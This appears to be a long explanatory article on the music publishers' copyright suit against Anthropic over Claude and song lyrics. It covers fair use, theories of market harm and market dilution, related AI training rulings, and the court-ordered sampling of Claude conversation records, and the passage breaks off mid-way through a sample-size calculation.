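# The music publishers' market-harm case against Claude and the 120,000 requests for AI-written lyrics

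## The lawsuit and the legal question of market harm

At a court hearing in San Jose, California, on 21 October 2026, Matt Oppenheim, a lawyer for a group of music publishers, said that Anthropic's AI chatbot, Claude, had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months. He argued that AI-generated material could crowd the market, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), which drew on Reuters for its account of the hearing.

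*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a copyright suit before Judge Eumi Lee in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing their copyrights by copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and again when Claude outputs those lyrics. Anthropic's main defence is fair use. Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors to decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use. One factor concerns the market for the copied work, and Oppenheim offered the figure to support the publishers' case on it. As of the latest reports, Judge Lee had not ruled on fair use.

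### The parties and what they own

Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) describes eight plaintiffs from three businesses. Concord, an independent publisher in Nashville, has rights in over 800,000 musical works. Six of the plaintiffs belong to Universal Music Publishing Group, one of the largest music publishers in the world. ABKCO, in New York, holds rights in songs by Sam Cooke and by Mick Jagger and Keith Richards, among others. Former OpenAI executives founded the defendant, Anthropic, in 2021. Anthropic runs Claude as a chatbot on its own website and also sells other companies access to the model, so people can use Claude inside another firm's software without knowing it.

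A music publisher owns or controls the copyright in a song's composition, meaning the tune and the words. Record labels usually hold the rights to the recording that people hear on Spotify. The publisher licenses the song on the songwriter's behalf, collects the money and pays the songwriter a share. Copyright gives the publisher the exclusive rights to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly display the work, and the publisher can license each right separately.

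Music publishers earn money from lyrics even without the music, so a chatbot that produces only text can affect their income. According to Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers license lyrics to Genius.com, Spotify, Apple Music, and lyrics databases such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, which supply Google. They also license lyrics for sheet music, karaoke products, greeting cards and merchandise.

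The suit covers the lyrics of 499 songs. The same publishers brought a second case against Anthropic in January 2026 over more than 20,000 works, one of five music-copyright suits that Fortune (2026) counted against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reported that the second case includes a claim that Anthropic downloaded pirated lyrics. News stories sometimes confuse the two cases. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported on a November 2026 ruling in the second case, in which a judge dismissed claims over the 20,000 songs with permission to amend them, and which did not affect the 499 songs.

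### How lyrics get into Claude and come out again

Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Concord Music Group's complaint describes how Anthropic builds it, as the publishers understood the process from outside. Anthropic first gathers a very large amount of text, by scraping websites (downloading their contents automatically) or by using collections that others have scraped. It removes material such as duplicates and offensive language, then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words that average about 3.5 characters for Claude. Training on these tokens sets the model's billions of parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions. Further training with feedback from people and from AI then turns the model into an assistant.

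The publishers pointed to Common Crawl, a large dataset of web pages that includes content from genius.com, lyrics.com and azlyrics.com. In 2023 they had to infer that Anthropic had copied their lyrics, partly because Claude could recite them. The copying is no longer in dispute. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's training text included the lyrics, among billions of other protected works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The company maintains that the lyrics were a by-product of collecting essentially all public text on the web, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

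The lyrics of a hit song appear on many web pages in nearly the same form. A model trained on the same sequence often enough may predict it word for word, even though it does not store songs as readable files. Before suing, the publishers asked Claude for the lyrics of Katy Perry's "Roar" and got back an almost identical copy. In Concord Music Group's motion of March 2026, the publishers say that direct requests produced verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for all 499 songs. Because those requests came from the publishers' own investigation, they are good evidence that Claude could reproduce the lyrics, but they don't show how often ordinary users asked for them.

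### Copies, adaptations and synthetic lyrics

The publishers object to three kinds of output. The requests below are invented, one for each.

- Copies of existing lyrics: "Give me the full words of 'Wild Horses' so I can sing along."
- Adaptations of existing lyrics: "Rewrite 'Wild Horses' for my sister's wedding, but keep most of the chorus."
- Synthetic lyrics, the publishers' term for new lyrics that Claude writes: "Write a country song about a lighthouse keeper who misses the sea."

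The third case involves ordinary requests for synthetic lyrics, and the number Oppenheim gave in court was for requests of this kind. The wording of a request does not determine what Claude returns. The publishers alleged in their complaint that Claude sometimes answered with their actual lyrics when a user had asked only for a song on some topic or a poem in the style of a certain songwriter.

A copy can infringe the right to reproduce a song, and an adaptation can infringe the right to make derivative works from it. A new song that borrows no protected wording infringes nothing, since nobody owns a theme or a genre. Such songs enter the case indirectly, because the alleged infringement is Anthropic's copying during training, and the publishers say this copying led to new lyrics that compete with theirs. They call this market dilution, meaning harm from a large supply of new works of the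 same kind, even if none of them infringes. Whether market dilution counts is a fair use question, mostly under the fourth factor.

### The four factors

Section 107 directs a court to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

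Courts weigh the four fair use factors together in light of the purposes of copyright, so a party does not automatically win by prevailing on three of them. The main issue under the first factor is usually whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The Supreme Court tightened this test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), treating transformation as a matter of degree and telling courts to balance it against the commercial nature of the use. Anthropic argues that training is transformative. The second and third factors look easier for the publishers, because copyright protects creative writing such as lyrics most strongly and the publishers say Anthropic used all or nearly all of each lyric.

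The clearest harm under the fourth factor is money the owner has already lost to market substitution, where people use the defendant's product in place of the original or a licensed copy. For example, someone who wants the words to a song might ask Claude instead of opening a licensed lyrics site. The site loses a visit, and if enough people do this, it will pay less for its next licence.

A court can consider such losses before they appear in a publisher's accounts. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a dispute over the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court also considered the effect of "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant". If such conduct would have a substantially adverse impact on the potential market for the original, the fourth factor weighs against fair use. One chatbot reciting one chorus to one user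 costs a publisher almost nothing, but the judge has to consider what a lyrics licence would be worth if every AI company did the same for everyone, without limit.

The finding on market harm depends a good deal on how one describes the conduct that is assumed to become widespread. Widespread recitation of lyrics on demand would fairly clearly hurt licensed lyrics sites. The effect on the market for 499 particular songs is much harder to work out if the conduct is described far more broadly, as training a general-purpose model on the public web.

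Besides sales of the work itself, the relevant market also includes licence fees, for which the publishers rely on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court ruling about a company that photocopied journal articles for its researchers. It also includes derivative works, which an owner would normally authorise others to make from the original, such as a remix or a karaoke version. Counting lost licence fees as harm can become circular, because anybody who copies without paying has by definition withheld a fee. Courts try to avoid this by asking whether the licensing market is real or likely to develop. The publishers' motion cites *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), which they read as holding that licences for a "handful" of works were enough to make a market more than hypothetical.

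### Who has to prove harm

Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the party who copied has to prove it. Concord Music Group's motion quotes the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), a case about a mash-up of Dr. Seuss and *Star Trek*, that the courts have "unequivocally placed the burden of proof on the proponent" of fair use. The Ninth Circuit is the appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Lee. The motion also cites *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), a case about a publisher's unlicensed use of a photographer's pictures, for the rule that to defeat the defence, a copyright owner "need only show" that the use would adversely affect the potential market if it became widespread.

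A plaintiff would pick these passages, but they are not entirely consistent. If Anthropic must prove the absence of harm, it is odd to speak of what the publishers need to show. The *McGucken* wording also omits *Campbell*'s "substantially", so the test is easier for an owner to meet. In practice both sides bring evidence, and the burden matters most when there is little of it, because gaps then count against Anthropic. Similarly, in *Campbell*, the Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew could not win summary judgment because the record contained no evidence on whether the parody hurt the market for a non-parody rap version of the song.

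### Why the question may need a trial

Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party gets it only by showing that there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and that the law entitles that party to win. A fact is material if it could change the outcome, and a dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could decide it for either side. The judge does not decide which witness is more believable and must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the motion.

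Both sides have asked for summary judgment. The publishers want rulings that Anthropic infringed and that fair use does not excuse it, while Anthropic wants a ruling that its use was fair and that it did not infringe, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog whose author joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Lee must consider each motion separately and could deny both.

Courts often decide fair use at this stage. The publishers cite *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit called the practice well established where no material facts are in dispute. In many cases the parties agree on what the defendant did and argue only about its legal significance. Market harm doesn't fit this pattern well. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that judges decide the final question of fair use as a matter of law, but it gave harm to actual or potential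 markets as an example of the underlying facts that a jury may have to find.

Suppose one economist testifies that AI-written lyrics are cutting songwriters' income and another testifies that they have no effect. If a reasonable jury could believe either economist, and the answer could change the result of weighing the four factors, Judge Lee cannot resolve the disagreement without a trial. The publishers asked for a jury when they filed the case. She could still rule without a trial if one side's evidence of harm, or of its absence, is too weak for a reasonable jury to accept, or if the other factors settle the matter whichever economist is right.

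### Dates of the case

- 18 October 2023: The publishers sue Anthropic in federal court in Nashville. The case later moves to California.
- January 2025: The court approves an agreement that Anthropic will maintain guardrails, measures to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide.
- 25 March 2025: Judge Lee refuses a preliminary injunction, as Claims Journal (2025) reported.
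- 26 March 2025: She dismisses three of the publishers' claims with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025).
- 6 October 2025: She lets the amended claims go ahead, the subject of Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*.
- 23 March 2026: The publishers move for partial summary judgment, a date from PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).
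- 20 April 2026: Anthropic files its own motion, according to PayAuthors.
- 17 August 2026: The publishers file their opposition and reply, which PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) covers.
- 8 September 2026: Anthropic files its reply, according to PayAuthors.
- 21 October 2026: Judge Lee hears argument on both motions.
- 30 October 2026: She holds a further hearing, which Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.

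## 2023 to mid-2025: from lost licence fees to market dilution

When the publishers sued in October 2023, they complained that Claude reproduced their lyrics and that Anthropic paid nothing for them. Three years later, Oppenheim argued that new material from AI crowds out human songwriting. That argument draws more on a government report from May 2025 and a June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit about books.

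### The harm in the 2023 complaint

The publishers first argued that Anthropic was harming them by avoiding licence fees. They said Claude did the same job as the licensed lyrics sites, but Anthropic had neither asked for a licence nor paid for one. The publishers and their songwriters therefore lost fees and control over the lyrics, and the sites that did pay faced a rival without that cost. Concord Music Group wrote that Anthropic was undermining "existing and future licensing markets in untold ways". The publishers could not yet detail the harm because they had not seen any of Anthropic's internal records.

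"Lost licence fees" covers two markets. Licensing lyrics for display was an established business in 2023, but licensing them for AI training was still mostly hypothetical. The publishers' claim to training fees depended on whether an AI company needs permission to train at all, which no court had decided.

One sentence in the complaint comes close to the later argument about market dilution. The publishers accused Anthropic of supplanting human creativity with "automated infringements that simulate genuine expressive works", but this accusation was still about infringement. When they complained about requests for new songs, they objected that Claude's answers included their lyrics. They did not yet object to new songs that used none of those lyrics.

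### The agreement on guardrails

Soon after suing, the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds a party while the case is under way. They wanted Anthropic to stop Claude from giving out their lyrics and to stop training on them. Anthropic filed its opposition in January 2024, when the case was still in Nashville (Anthropic, 2024).

The two sides settled their dispute over Claude's answers in the January 2025 agreement, which covered guardrails that Anthropic had already built. This left only training in dispute. Judge Lee treated the agreement as resolving the output part of the injunction request, according to *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of her rulings by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

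The publishers can still claim damages for copying that took place before the agreement. If the guardrails work, Claude will reproduce fewer of their lyrics, which reduces the most obvious kind of market substitution. But guardrails against copying don't stop Claude from writing new songs. The publishers therefore had good reason to argue that these songs would cause harm that continued after January 2025, although they did not make that argument in the injunction dispute.

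### Why Judge Lee refused an injunction

Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it. On 25 March 2025 Judge Lee found no irreparable harm and did not consider the other three requirements.

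She also thought the request too broad. The publishers wanted the order to cover far more than the songs in the suit. Loeb & Loeb described it as covering hundreds of thousands of works, including songs that the publishers had yet to acquire. Anthropic would have had no clear way to tell which text to leave out of training. An Anthropic spokesperson called the request "disruptive and amorphous", Claims Journal reported.

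The publishers alleged harm to their reputation and their market. Their evidence on reputation mostly concerned Claude's answers, which Judge Lee thought the guardrails agreement had dealt with. On the market for existing licences, the publishers had no evidence that they had lost a deal or accepted worse terms because of Claude. According to passages of her order quoted in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025), their sworn statements called unlicensed use "damaging" or "harmful" without identifying any particular damage. The publishers also argued that they had lost control over the songs. The judge replied that every infringement involves some loss of control, so this argument would entitle every copyright owner to an injunction.

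That left the market for training licences. The publishers argued that other AI companies would pay less to license lyrics if Anthropic could train on them for free. In an order quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, Judge Lee faulted the publishers' statements for not specifying how, if at all, Anthropic's training had affected their negotiations with other developers. She added that if other developers do buy licences, the harm is "compensable", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. A court can use the prices in actual deals to calculate damages.

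Judge Lee's more basic objection was that the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market for AI training while fair use was still unsettled. If training on lyrics is fair use, Anthropic never needed a licence, and the publishers have lost no fee that copyright entitled them to. She refused to grant extraordinary relief based on a right that had not yet been established.

She did not decide the fourth factor or consider whether the publishers would probably win. A loss that money can repair does not meet the test for an injunction, but it still counts under the fourth factor if copyright protects the market in question. Proof that AI companies pay for lyrics, for example, hurts the publishers at the injunction stage because it makes the harm look easier to compensate, but helps them under the fourth factor because it makes the licensing market look real.

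The publishers received a warning about their evidence, and another the next day, when Judge Lee dismissed their claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users. The publishers had referred only to unidentified users who "might" ask for lyrics. At the hearing, according to Loeb & Loeb, they appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had written at least some of the example prompts. Lee later let an amended version of these claims proceed, but in March 2025 the publishers could say very little about what real users asked Claude for.

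### The Copyright Office's third kind of harm

The US Copyright Office registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. Courts may find its views persuasive but do not have to follow them. On 9 May 2025 it released a "pre-publication" version of the third part of its study of AI, on generative AI training. The Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, the day before, and reportedly fired the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025).

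On the first factor, the Office accepted that training a model on a large and diverse dataset will often be transformative, which favours AI companies. On the fourth, it described lost sales, lost licensing opportunities and market dilution as separate harms. The first two were familiar, but the Office admitted that it was in "uncharted territory" on dilution, in a passage that appears in *US Copyright Office draft on AI training is sparking controversy*.

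The Office saw no reason to limit the fourth factor's wording, "the effect of the use", to one kind of effect. It pointed to the speed and scale at which AI systems produce content. If a system produces many works of the same kind as those in its training data, each author faces more competition for sales, and audiences have more trouble finding the author's work. In the Office's example, thousands of new AI-written romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones on which the AI had trained.

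The Office also mentioned that AI-made music can dilute royalty pools. A streaming service typically pays rightsholders from a royalty pool, a fixed sum that it shares out in proportion to streams. Suppose the pool is $100 million and AI-made tracks account for 3% of streams. The other rightsholders then share $97 million instead of $100 million, even if people play their songs as often as before. Lyrics can draw on the pool only if somebody sets them to music, records the result and uploads it.

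Universal Music Group, the parent company of several of the plaintiffs, had made this point in its comments to the Office before any judge had adopted the dilution theory. The Office quoted those comments in its report. It relied largely on comments from people and companies with a stake in the outcome and did not measure lost sales itself, so the report is more useful as a reading of the statute than as evidence of harm. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025) called dilution perhaps the most controversial part of the report and "a new (and untested)" theory.

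### Bartz v. Anthropic: competition does not count

Two judges of the Northern District of California, Judge Lee's court, took up the idea in June 2025. In the first case, which was also about Claude, three authors had sued Anthropic for copying their books, some downloaded from pirate sites and others bought and scanned. On 23 June Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025).

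Alsup found training highly transformative. In his view, Claude learned from books in order to write something different, much as an aspiring writer does. He then considered how training might have hurt the authors' market.

The judge first noted that the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user a copy of their books, and he said their case would have been different if it had. The music publishers' case differs in this way, because they say they got Claude to output their lyrics word for word.

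The authors also argued that training would lead to an explosion of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed this was true. He compared it with teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces more competing books, and held that the Copyright Act is not concerned with that sort of displacement. He wrote that the Act promotes original works and does not protect authors against competition. He cited *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit excused a games company for copying Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console.

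Finally, he accepted that a market for training licences could develop but held that the Act does not entitle authors to exploit it.

Alsup assumed a flood of competing works for the sake of argument, so evidence about it could not have changed his answer. If Judge Lee follows him, the number of requests Claude received for synthetic lyrics, even 120,000, will not affect dilution under the fourth factor. She doesn't have to follow him, because judges of the same district court do not bind one another. The case also produced no appeals ruling on the point. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

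### Kadrey v. Meta: competition counts, with evidence

On 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta won, so the outcome on training was much the same as in Alsup's case, but MBHB's *Copywrong* (2025) called the reasoning "substantially different".

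The authors had argued two kinds of harm, and Chhabria rejected both. They said that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 words. They also claimed as harm the loss of the fees Meta would have paid for training licences. According to *Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case*, Chhabria held that authors are not entitled to the market for licensing books as AI training material. He reasoned that counting every unpaid fee as harm would be circular.

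The music publishers had alleged these harms in 2023. They have much stronger facts on reproduction than the book authors did, but two judges on Judge Lee's court had now ruled against the training-fee theory within three days.

Chhabria called a third argument, market dilution, "far more promising" (quoted in Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models*, 2025). His reasoning was roughly as follows.

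1. Copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create, so harm to the market is the most important thing to examine.
2. The harm that counts is substitution. A savage review may ruin a book's sales, but nobody buys the review in place of the book, and such losses don't count.
3. A reader who buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human-written one has replaced one with the other, whether or not the AI copied any wording. Chhabria called this indirect substitution.
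4. In most copyright cases indirect substitution hardly matters, because one new work displaces very few sales. A language model can "generate literally millions of secondary works", in the words that Mass Law Blog quoted, with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.
5. No earlier case had turned on this kind of harm. But no earlier technology had posed the same threat, and fair use is flexible enough to take account of a new one.

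He openly disagreed with Alsup's opinion, saying that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that one person can use to produce countless competing works.

Chhabria expected the effect to vary with the type of work and the author's reputation. He thought the market for typical romance and spy novels could shrink substantially. People who want a book by a particular famous writer will still buy it, but AI-written books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", a line that Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quoted. Similarly, he expected lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson to suffer, but perhaps not the most celebrated one.

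Chhabria included songs among the things with which AI could flood the market, which helps the music publishers, but his remarks about fame help them less. The complaint lists "Every Breath You Take", "American Pie" and "Uptown Funk", and someone who wants to hear one of those is unlikely to settle for a new song by Claude. By his reasoning, the people most at risk are songwriters who are not yet known, and few of them wrote any of the 499 songs. The publishers could respond by pointing to the royalty pool, since a smaller share for everyone reduces the income of famous songs too.

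### The evidence that was missing in Kadrey

Chhabria developed the dilution theory but found that the authors had almost nothing to support it. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment, and he had raised it himself at a hearing in May. Even then, they offered no meaningful evidence of how Llama's present or expected output would affect sales of their books. He described their showing as "so weak that it does not move the needle".

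Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales. This may not prove much, because dilution is a prediction about what happens as AI-written books pile up, and early sales figures after one model's release are a poor test of it. But Meta's evidence went essentially unanswered. On that record, Chhabria wrote, "the fourth factor can only favor Meta", in the closing passage quoted in Sookman (2025), *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*.

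Chhabria's opinion suggests that a stronger case would need to show that the model can write works of the relevant kind, that these compete with the copyright owner's own works, and that they reduce sales or probably will. He also wanted to know how the threat from models trained on the authors' books compared with the threat that would exist if developers could not copy those books. If a model would write equally good thrillers without them, copying them caused little of the harm.

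The standard of proof is harder to pin down. Because he considered Meta's use highly transformative, the authors had to win "decisively" on the fourth factor to win overall (Chauvet and Lam, 2025, *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works*). Yet he also wrote that if they had presented "any evidence" of dilution on which a jury could find for them, the fourth factor would have had to go to a jury (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). The two statements are consistent because they apply to different stages. A modest amount of evidence is enough to avoid losing at summary judgment, but winning takes a good deal more. Publishers who mainly want to stop Anthropic from winning without a trial need to meet only the lower standard.

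Chhabria went further and predicted that copyright owners with better evidence would often win. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) pointed out that such remarks are dicta, meaning comments the judge didn't need in order to decide the case. His discussion of dilution is also largely dicta, since Meta won. Another judge can adopt the reasoning but can't treat it as a settled rule. Still, the discussion gave the publishers a theory that a judge had endorsed and a list of evidence to collect, and they relied on it in March 2026.

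### Should competition from new works count?

Opponents of dilution object that copyright gives an owner rights over a particular work, but no right to be free of rivals. They see the income an old song loses to a new, non-infringing one as the result of ordinary competition, which copyright law is supposed to encourage. In December 2026 the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opened its series *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* with an instalment subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement".

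The legal version of the objection starts from *Campbell*, where the Supreme Court separated market substitution, which counts under the fourth factor, from other ways a new work can reduce demand for an old one. According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), Chhabria departed from this by counting indirect and speculative effects as harm. Authors Alliance represents authors who want their work to circulate widely and tends to favour broad fair use. JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn't Say About Fair Use* drew a similar limit from the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision, where the concern was that one specific work would replace another. Losses to a whole class of works, such as country songs, would then fall outside the inquiry.

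Chhabria responded to the argument from *Campbell* that he did apply the substitution test, because a reader who buys an AI-written novel has chosen a substitute. Supporters of dilution can also point out that the slogan about competition doesn't address the publishers' objection, which is to the copying for training. The publishers think a court deciding whether to excuse that copying should consider its consequences. A human songwriter who learned from the radio needed no such excuse, because listening is not copying.

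This seems a good reply to the slogan. It is less effective against *Sega*, where the defendant, Accolade, copied without permission, used what it learned to make competing products, and still won. Accolade, however, copied code to get at functional details that copyright does not protect, and it sold a handful of games. Lyrics are entirely expression, and Claude can keep writing new ones. But much of what a model takes from a large number of songs is also unprotected, such as rhyme schemes, typical subjects and the habit of putting the title in the chorus. If dilution comes mainly from Claude's grasp of these conventions, the publishers would be claiming harm from the use of things they don't own.

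The other worry is how far a dilution rule would reach. In a brief about OpenAI, the Authors Alliance warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Search engines, research databases and other tools that copy works in bulk also help people write new works, some of which compete with the originals. Chhabria relied on scale to exclude such cases but did not say how many new works are too many.

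### Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the return of the licence fee

While dilution was gaining attention, the older theory of lost training fees fared better in another court. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in Delaware against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built an AI search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross trained its system on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The contractor's writers framed the questions using thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Bibas found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair.

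Bibas gave two reasons for his finding on the fourth factor. Ross meant to build a market substitute for Westlaw, and "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Sag thought the opinion barely engaged with the relevant case law, but he allowed that the fourth-factor finding might not be unreasonable, given how directly Ross competed.

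The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. According to Mills, the court also found that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text was developing rapidly. Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI search tools on them, and the lack of licences to outsiders did not prove that no market existed.

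The decision gives Judge Lee little guidance on dilution. Ross's system found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, so it could not have flooded any market with new works. The Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test its reasoning almost at once. The court's treatment of training licences is more useful to the publishers because it conflicts with both Alsup's and Chhabria's rulings. None of the three rulings binds Judge Lee.

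### The dispute in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 lawyers still regarded dilution as an open question, and Law360's *IP Notebook* called it an "unsettled copyright theory". The largest dispute over it was in New York, where authors and news publishers were suing OpenAI and motions for summary judgment on fair use were pending before Judge Sidney Stein. The Authors Alliance filed its brief against dilution there, and Kang counted 55 other outside participants, probably a record.

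The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed on the other side. It argued that OpenAI was wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that cases like *Sega*, about copying software to make compatible products, are different from AI training. It also argued that robust markets for AI training licences now exist and that courts should count harm to them. The publishers' 2023 complaint had described this as a "future" market, and Judge Lee had found it too speculative to support an injunction.

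## 2025: the court orders Anthropic to hand over a sample of Claude conversations

On 25 March 2025, the day Judge Lee refused the injunction, another judge on the case ordered Anthropic to hand over a sample of its records of what real users asked Claude for. The records cover six months, as does Oppenheim's October 2026 figure of nearly 120,000 requests.

### Why the judge chose a sample

Before trial, each side in a US lawsuit must give the other the relevant evidence it holds, a stage called discovery. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen handles discovery disputes in this case. In early March 2025 the publishers wanted every prompt that asked Claude for song lyrics and every output that contained them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Disagree on Prompt Discovery Scope* (2025).

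Anthropic objected that the suit covered only certain songs, 500 at that point. But the company had said that customers do not typically use Claude to find lyrics, and the publishers argued that they had a right to test that claim. Anthropic acknowledged that typical use "could be relevant". Van Keulen set out these positions on 11 March in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Tentative Rulings and Setting Discovery Hearing* (2025).

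The two sides had negotiated over search terms for months with little success. Anthropic said that searching all its records for the lyrics of any song was technically infeasible, and van Keulen found this plausible. She suggested a sample instead, because a large enough random sample can be used to estimate what share of all the records concerns lyrics, without a list of every song to search for. She warned both sides that they would have to accept results that were "good but decidedly not perfect".

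### Six months of Claude.ai records

On 25 March 2025, Judge Van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Anthropic to hand over a "statistically significant" sample of prompts and outputs from September 2023 to March 2024 (*Order Resolving Discovery Disputes*, 2025). Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, pointed out that statisticians normally use that phrase for the result of a test, and took the judge to mean a representative sample (*Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, 2025).

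Chen gave the exact dates as 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024 and described the dataset as hundreds of millions of records from Claude.ai. The precise number is under seal. Claude.ai is Anthropic's own chatbot, so the dataset seems to leave out requests that reached Claude through other companies' software. It also dates from a period when Claude had far fewer users than it has now. Newer evidence may emerge, since in July 2026 a federal judge told Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs, according to *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). Half were to come from before 28 January, when the publishers filed their second suit, and half from the eight weeks after it.

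The 2025 sample also had to include records from before and after the publishers sued on 18 October 2023. Van Keulen did not explain this requirement, but it makes sense for at least two reasons. If Anthropic tightened its guardrails after the lawsuit began, later records alone would understate how often Claude had been giving out lyrics. The lawsuit may also have changed what people typed, since anyone who read about it could ask Claude for the lyrics to a famous song.

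Anthropic had to keep each prompt together with its output. Van Keulen also barred the company from arguing later that the sample did not represent the full six months. Anthropic can still dispute how the publishers classify what they find in the sample.

The publishers had also asked for users' names and email addresses. Van Keulen let Anthropic replace these with codes, provided each user's code stayed attached to their prompts. This protects privacy while letting the publishers tell whether fifty requests came from fifty people or one. Anthropic had to identify its own employees and any accounts it knew belonged to the publishers.

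### How large a sample has to be

The two sides could not agree on how many records Anthropic should produce. Both relied on versions of a standard calculation, Cochran's formula:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of records to draw, *p* is the expected share of records that concern lyrics, and *e* is the margin of error. The value of *z* depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At that level, about 95 in 100 samples of this size would give an estimate within *e* of the true share.

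The formula comes from how much random samples vary. The share found in a sample of *n* records has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), and in about 95% of samples it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true share. Setting *e* equal to that distance and solving for *n* gives the formula. An opinion poll on an evenly divided question needs about 1,070 people for a margin of three percentage points.

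A margin of three points would be useless for lyrics. If the true share is 0.01%, the poll's answer would be "somewhere between zero and 3%". For rare events it is more sensible to express the margin as a fraction of the share itself. Calling this relative margin *r*, so that *e* = *rp*, turns the formula into:

$$n = \frac{z^2(1-p)}{r^2 p}$$

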